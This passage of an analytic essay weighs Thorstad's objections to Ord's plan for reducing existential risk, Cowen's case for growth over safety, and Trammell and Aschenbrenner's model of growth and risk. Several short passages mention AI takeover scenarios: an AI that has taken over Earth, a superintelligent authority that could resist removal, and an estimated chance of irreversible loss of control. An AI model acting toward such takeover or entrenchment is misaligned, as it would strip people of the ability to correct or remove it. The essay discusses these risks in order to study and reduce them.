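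Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord explains what greater wisdom would be or why it would reduce risk so much. He takes as an example unity, one of the virtues Ord hopes humanity will acquire. A country with 5 percent of the world's people might neglect the other 95 percent. If it joined a united world, it would consider the safety of twenty times as many people, but Thorstad thinks this increase is far too small to reduce risk that much.

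This calculation leaves out the main benefit of unity. Rival countries can drive one another into risks that none of them wants, and a united world would have no rival to race against. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that managing technology would not be very hard if humanity could act as a single player. But he told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers might by itself remove only about a tenth of the total risk.

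Thorstad also doubts that governments will be patient enough, since voters may reject one that cares much more about the distant future than they do. At a risk of one in six per century, voters would not need much patience to support reducing it, because they and their children are in danger. Self-interest could therefore motivate much of the early reduction in risk. It would be a much weaker motive for reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million, when almost all the benefit would go to people not yet born. Thorstad's objection is strongest at that later stage, which Ord's plan also requires.

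Several modest improvements could still combine into a large one. Three independent safeguards that each cut the risk to a sixth would together reduce it more than two-hundredfold. Thorstad allows that a combination of virtues might be enough but says nobody has made a detailed case for it. Real safeguards also tend to fail together, since a war or a bad government could weaken them all at once.

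Thorstad thinks space settlement is even less promising. It would protect people mainly from natural disasters, which make up a tiny part of the total risk Ord estimates. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop an AI that had taken over Earth, and people could carry an engineered disease there. Settlements around other stars would be safer because of the distance, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia. This is a good argument against relying on space to end the present danger, but Ord does not rely on it for that. Distant settlements might still help with the long decline in risk afterwards, when even natural risks would have to fall.

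### What AI changes

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could in theory bring the risk down much faster than any of these. It might detect secret weapons programmes, design vaccines quickly and check that countries keep their agreements. Thorstad mentions the idea that superintelligence might put civilization under a single authority able to manage every other danger, but sets it aside as too complicated for his paper. That leaves a large gap in his case, because this is the only proposal that could plausibly cut risk a hundredfold within a few decades.

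But AI is also the largest danger on Ord's list, and an authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project could also block any attempt to remove it. Ord counts an inescapable tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so a ruler who abolished war and plague this way might only replace one kind of catastrophe with another. Even a mild government of this sort could disappoint. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a future without any near-term catastrophe could still fall far short of what was possible. When Ord gives humanity an even chance of success, he means that it both survives and does well.

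When Ord reviewed the subject in 2024, he found reasons for hope and for worry. The AI he had feared most in 2020 learned by playing games to win and had no information about human values. Language models, by contrast, had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the problem had become how to get them to be guided by it. They were also not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals of their own. Ord hoped developers might use such models to make later systems safer, though he expected people to build agents out of them, as developers have since done.

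Ord was more worried about the companies. Training the models took so much computing power that the leading laboratories had come to depend on very large firms, and by 2023 Microsoft and Google were racing each other to put AI into their products. He feared that this would make it harder for a laboratory to stop if it thought a system was becoming too dangerous.

In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to study the risks. This supports Ord's prediction that people will pay attention as a danger becomes obvious. It is much weaker evidence that rivals will hold back for one another's sake, since signing a declaration requires little of a government. The United States had also tried to slow a competitor in 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Covid gives another reason for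 caution, because by Ord's account countries cooperated for only a few months before old divisions returned.

If the danger from AI passes once the first very capable systems are safely in use, rivals might find it easier to cooperate over AI than over nuclear weapons. Their agreement would need to last only years or decades, while Cowen's objections to world government apply mainly to arrangements that must last for centuries. But if a careless developer could build a disastrous system at any later time, AI would remain a state risk, and somebody would have to guard against it indefinitely.

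## Whether a short future favours growth over safety

Cowen puts sustainable growth first. He also gives future people full weight, which might seem to favour putting safety above everything else, since nobody can benefit from growth after civilization ends. Part of his reason for favouring growth is that he doubts civilization will last long enough for safety to outweigh everything else.

### Neither too long nor too short

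When Patel asked about the Stanford talk in 2020, Cowen recalled that his argument works only if the time horizon is neither too long nor too short. If civilization has only decades left, faster growth has little time to compound. If it could last for millions of years, so much is at stake that people should focus on safety and care little about growth. Over several centuries, growth matters enormously, but the future is not so large that protecting it outweighs everything else. In the talk, which a commenter quoted under Max_Daniel's post, Cowen said there was "not so much value out there that we should just play it safe" in every respect.

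In the same discussion, Max_Daniel compared growth of 3 percent a year with growth of 2 percent. Over 500 years, the faster economy doubles about 21 times and the slower one about 14 times, so the faster one ends up roughly 130 times larger. That is about as big as the difference between the world in 1900 and today. Over 50 years, the faster economy ends up only 1.6 times larger.

Over millions of years the gain from faster growth becomes small again, because exponential growth eventually runs into physical limits. Max_Daniel quoted a calculation that ten thousand more years of growth at the current rate would multiply the economy by 10^200, while our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. If the limit is an economy 10^24 times larger than today's, growth of 2 percent would reach it in about 2,800 years and growth of 3 percent in about 1,900. Growing at 3 percent would therefore add about 900 years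 at the limit, which is less than a tenth of a percent of a million-year future. Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about as much.

Jason Crawford, who writes about progress studies, replied that he did not trust his own ability to extrapolate so far, and suggested giving the remote future less weight because we know so little about it. Such ignorance is a good reason to doubt any particular limit on growth. But if the economy could keep growing far beyond that limit, extinction would also destroy far more.

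### What a safer century is worth

A result in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* helps Cowen, although Thorstad aimed it at people who think reducing existential risk is astronomically important. It uses the same simple model, with a constant risk *r* per century. If each century is worth *v*, the whole future is worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Now suppose people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk but do nothing about later centuries. This raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, or *v*/*r* in total. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

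Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of civilization whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 2 percent, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to protect. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less the higher we think the risk is. On Cowen's figure of 700 years, cutting this century's risk by one point is worth about seven and a half years of civilization. If the risk were only 1 percent per century, the same cut would be worth a hundred years.

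Thorstad also considered the case where later centuries are better than this one, perhaps because more people are alive or people live longer. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries as good as the present one.

| How the value of a century grows | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
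| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

Even a permanent reduction in risk adds little to civilization's expected future if the risk is high. If people cut a risk of 20 percent per century by a tenth in every future century, the expected future grows by only five-ninths of a century.

Cowen's pessimism therefore supports his priorities. If war will probably end civilization within several centuries, preventing it this century gives civilization only limited extra time. But even a few extra years of life for the whole world would be an enormous achievement, and Thorstad does not claim otherwise. The table also creates a difficulty for Cowen, because the more growth improves later centuries, the greater the loss if civilization ends before then.

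### A small chance of a long future

The blog Applied Divinity Studies made the main reply in a 34-page review of *Stubborn Attachments*. Cowen called the review excellent and excerpted it in Marginal Revolution's *The Moral Foundations of Progress*. The review covers three possible futures, in which humanity lasts less than 100 years, less than 1,000 years, or more than a million. Someone who is 99 percent sure of the less-than-1,000-year future and gives the longest one only 1 percent should still care mostly about the longest, because it contains so much more.

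Suppose civilization has a 1 percent chance of enjoying a million safe centuries if it gets through this one. That possibility is worth 10,000 centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point then adds an average of 100 centuries, compared with seven and a half years on Cowen's forecast alone. Cowen would have to put the chance of the long future below about 1 in 130,000 for it to matter less than the short one.

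The calculation assumes that later centuries would be safe, which Thorstad doubts, and that precautions taken now would work equally well in the world where a long future is possible. Doubts about these assumptions are reasons to lower the 1 percent, but hardly to 1 in 130,000. Cowen would also have trouble defending such certainty, since he offered the 700-year figure half in jest and later said that AI had made the future radically unpredictable.

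### Cowen's answers

Cowen mostly rejects the method of calculation instead of arguing about the probability. He told Patel that this kind of reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice. He worried that people who think this way would care only about settling space and stop caring about the world they live in. He wanted a morality that "works for humans on earth".

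This objection is much stronger against a one-in-a-trillion chance than against a one-in-a-hundred chance. People regularly buy insurance against dangers less likely than 1 percent, and this is not usually seen as a case of Pascal's wager. The huge size of the future at stake is not by itself a reason for suspicion, though it may seem like one.

In 2019, the economist Eli Dourado asked how much growth Cowen would give up for safety. Cowen replied in *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, published in the Cato Institute's online magazine, Cato Unbound, that he did not want to maximize the expected value of civilization and would place "special weight on the costs of extinction". He would refuse a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the galaxy and a 49 percent chance of destroying it, even though the bet improves the average outcome by 2 percent. He added that his arguments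 apply best to outcomes within the range of current economic growth.

Cowen raised the bet again with the philosopher William MacAskill in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022). The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had told Cowen he would accept it. MacAskill would not, but suggested better odds might be acceptable, so Cowen offered a 90 percent chance of doubling everything, played 200 times. The expected payoff is about 10^51 times the stake, but the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 1.4 billion.

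Cowen concluded that utilitarian calculation works for questions of moderate size, such as whether rent control is good policy, but fails when the stakes are the whole world. MacAskill found this arbitrary. If it is right to save ten lives instead of one, he asked, at what number does the reasoning stop working? He preferred to blame the way expected-value theory multiplies small probabilities by enormous values. Cowen replied that some of the paradoxes involve no probabilities at all, such as the "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives.

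Cowen is right that these paradoxes are unsolved, but his answers do not justify favouring growth over safety. Refusing the bet and giving extinction special weight are both reasons to spend more on safety. They are compatible with ignoring the very long future if its value levels off, so that a million centuries are not much better than seven. In that case, extinction would still be terrible, but the remote future would not dominate every decision. That position is coherent, but it comes close to giving later people less weight, which Cowen refuses to do. It would also make his forecast unnecessary, because growth could still matter even if civilization lasted a million years.

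Cowen's most practical answer is that better institutions improve both growth and stability, so people can often pursue both. In the discussion under Max_Daniel's post, Applied Divinity Studies paraphrased a private exchange, reporting that Cowen accepted that the far future matters in expected-value calculations but thought this was still a reason to improve institutions. Cowen told Dourado that his book offers no solution for cases where growth and safety conflict, and he thinks such cases are uncommon in practice.

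### Growth as a way to become safe

Patel suggested that only growth might solve the problems a civilization is bound to face eventually, and Cowen agreed. If that is right, growth and safety may not conflict even over a very long future. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner worked out when this would be true. Aschenbrenner had written an earlier version as a student at Columbia, and Cowen liked it, posted it on his blog and gave him a grant.

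In their model, new technology makes the world both richer and more dangerous. A planner decides how to divide the economy's output between consumption and safety. While people are fairly poor, they value extra consumption highly and spend nothing on safety, so risk rises. As they get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so they spend a growing share of output on safety, and risk eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows the same pattern as countries develop.

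The yearly hazard in the model is a constant multiplied by *A*^α*x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential output that people consume. Risk falls fast enough for civilization to have a chance of lasting only under two conditions:

- β must be greater than α. This means people could reduce the hazard by keeping consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.
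- A number called γ, which measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption, must be greater than 1. Each doubling of consumption then adds less to well-being than the last, and well-being approaches a ceiling. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a γ of 1.5, growth of 2 percent and a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year. In this example, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now and eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving roughly every 170 years. Civilization has about a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time at dangerous levels of technology. As Clancy (2023) explains in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, faster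 growth can increase the danger each year while shortening the dangerous period. If growth stopped altogether, people would stay at a dangerous level forever, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

This supports Cowen's policy but contradicts his forecast. He expects growth to make weapons cheaper until somebody uses them, and doubts that any defence will hold. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh* (Then Do Better, recorded in 2021), Aschenbrenner pointed out that growth may be harmful in such a world. If growth makes weapons cheaper, slower growth might give civilization 1,500 years instead of 700.

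This criticism seriously weakens the horizon argument. Max_Daniel's 130-fold gain assumes that civilization lasts 500 years at either growth rate. If it ends when technology reaches a certain level, faster growth takes people through the same levels of wealth in less time and leaves them no richer at the end. Aschenbrenner thinks safety technology might contain even a $10,000 nuclear weapon, perhaps with radiation monitors on every street corner. He would act on that possibility because most of the future's expected value depends on it. In December 2025, Cowen recommended the newest version of the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) without mentioning his forecast.

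The model creates another problem for Cowen. If γ is above 1, more wealth eventually does people little good. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, people today already have about two-thirds of the well-being that unlimited consumption could give. If civilization can expect another 700 years at a constant risk, permanently raising growth from 2 to 3 percent would add only about 1.3 percent to the value of the whole future, as much as removing a 1.3 percent risk of immediate extinction. If instead every doubling of consumption added equally to well-being, the faster growth would add about 38 percent (assuming in both cases that people now value a year of life at four years' consumption). So the horizon argument is much stronger when γ is 1 or less, but civilization is then doomed in this model.

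### Where the model may fail

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that somebody chooses safety policy sensibly for the whole world. Carl Shulman objected to the early version in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries, however rich, may pay for weapons and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent risk from falling. This is very close to Cowen's worry about war, which greater wealth does not obviously remove.

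Thorstad raised a different objection, that the worst risks come from advances in technology, not from how much people consume (Harris's 2023 *Summary* of his paper). Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their later model answers this, because in it technology raises the hazard directly. But they acknowledge that their result covers only a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk speeds up together. If laws and safety measures improve at their own pace, speeding up technology alone can make catastrophe certain in a world that might have survived. Aschenbrenner told Yeoh that political coordination might have this problem.

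Some of the danger may also be what Ord calls transition risk, which people face when they invent something. If each dangerous invention carries a fixed risk, making it sooner does not change the total. But if trying many inventions at once is more dangerous than trying them one by one, faster growth raises the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the newest version of their paper, that the safest growth rate may therefore be finite, though it is above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger. They also say that this rate "may easily be high" (2025). This is a good argument against stopping growth, but it does not show that the fastest sustainable growth is the safest.

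In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled this trade-off for AI. Delay helps if developers use it for safety research. By itself, it does not make each stronger system less dangerous to build, and it prolongs the danger from systems already in use. In Gan's scenario, which is based on other forecasters' judgements, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control. If a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI up to a year late, that chance could fall to 8 percent, but customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would get from AI over five years. Even if the delay put the whole economy a year behind, at 2 percent growth people would be only about 2 percent poorer in each later year, a small loss over Cowen's horizon of several centuries.
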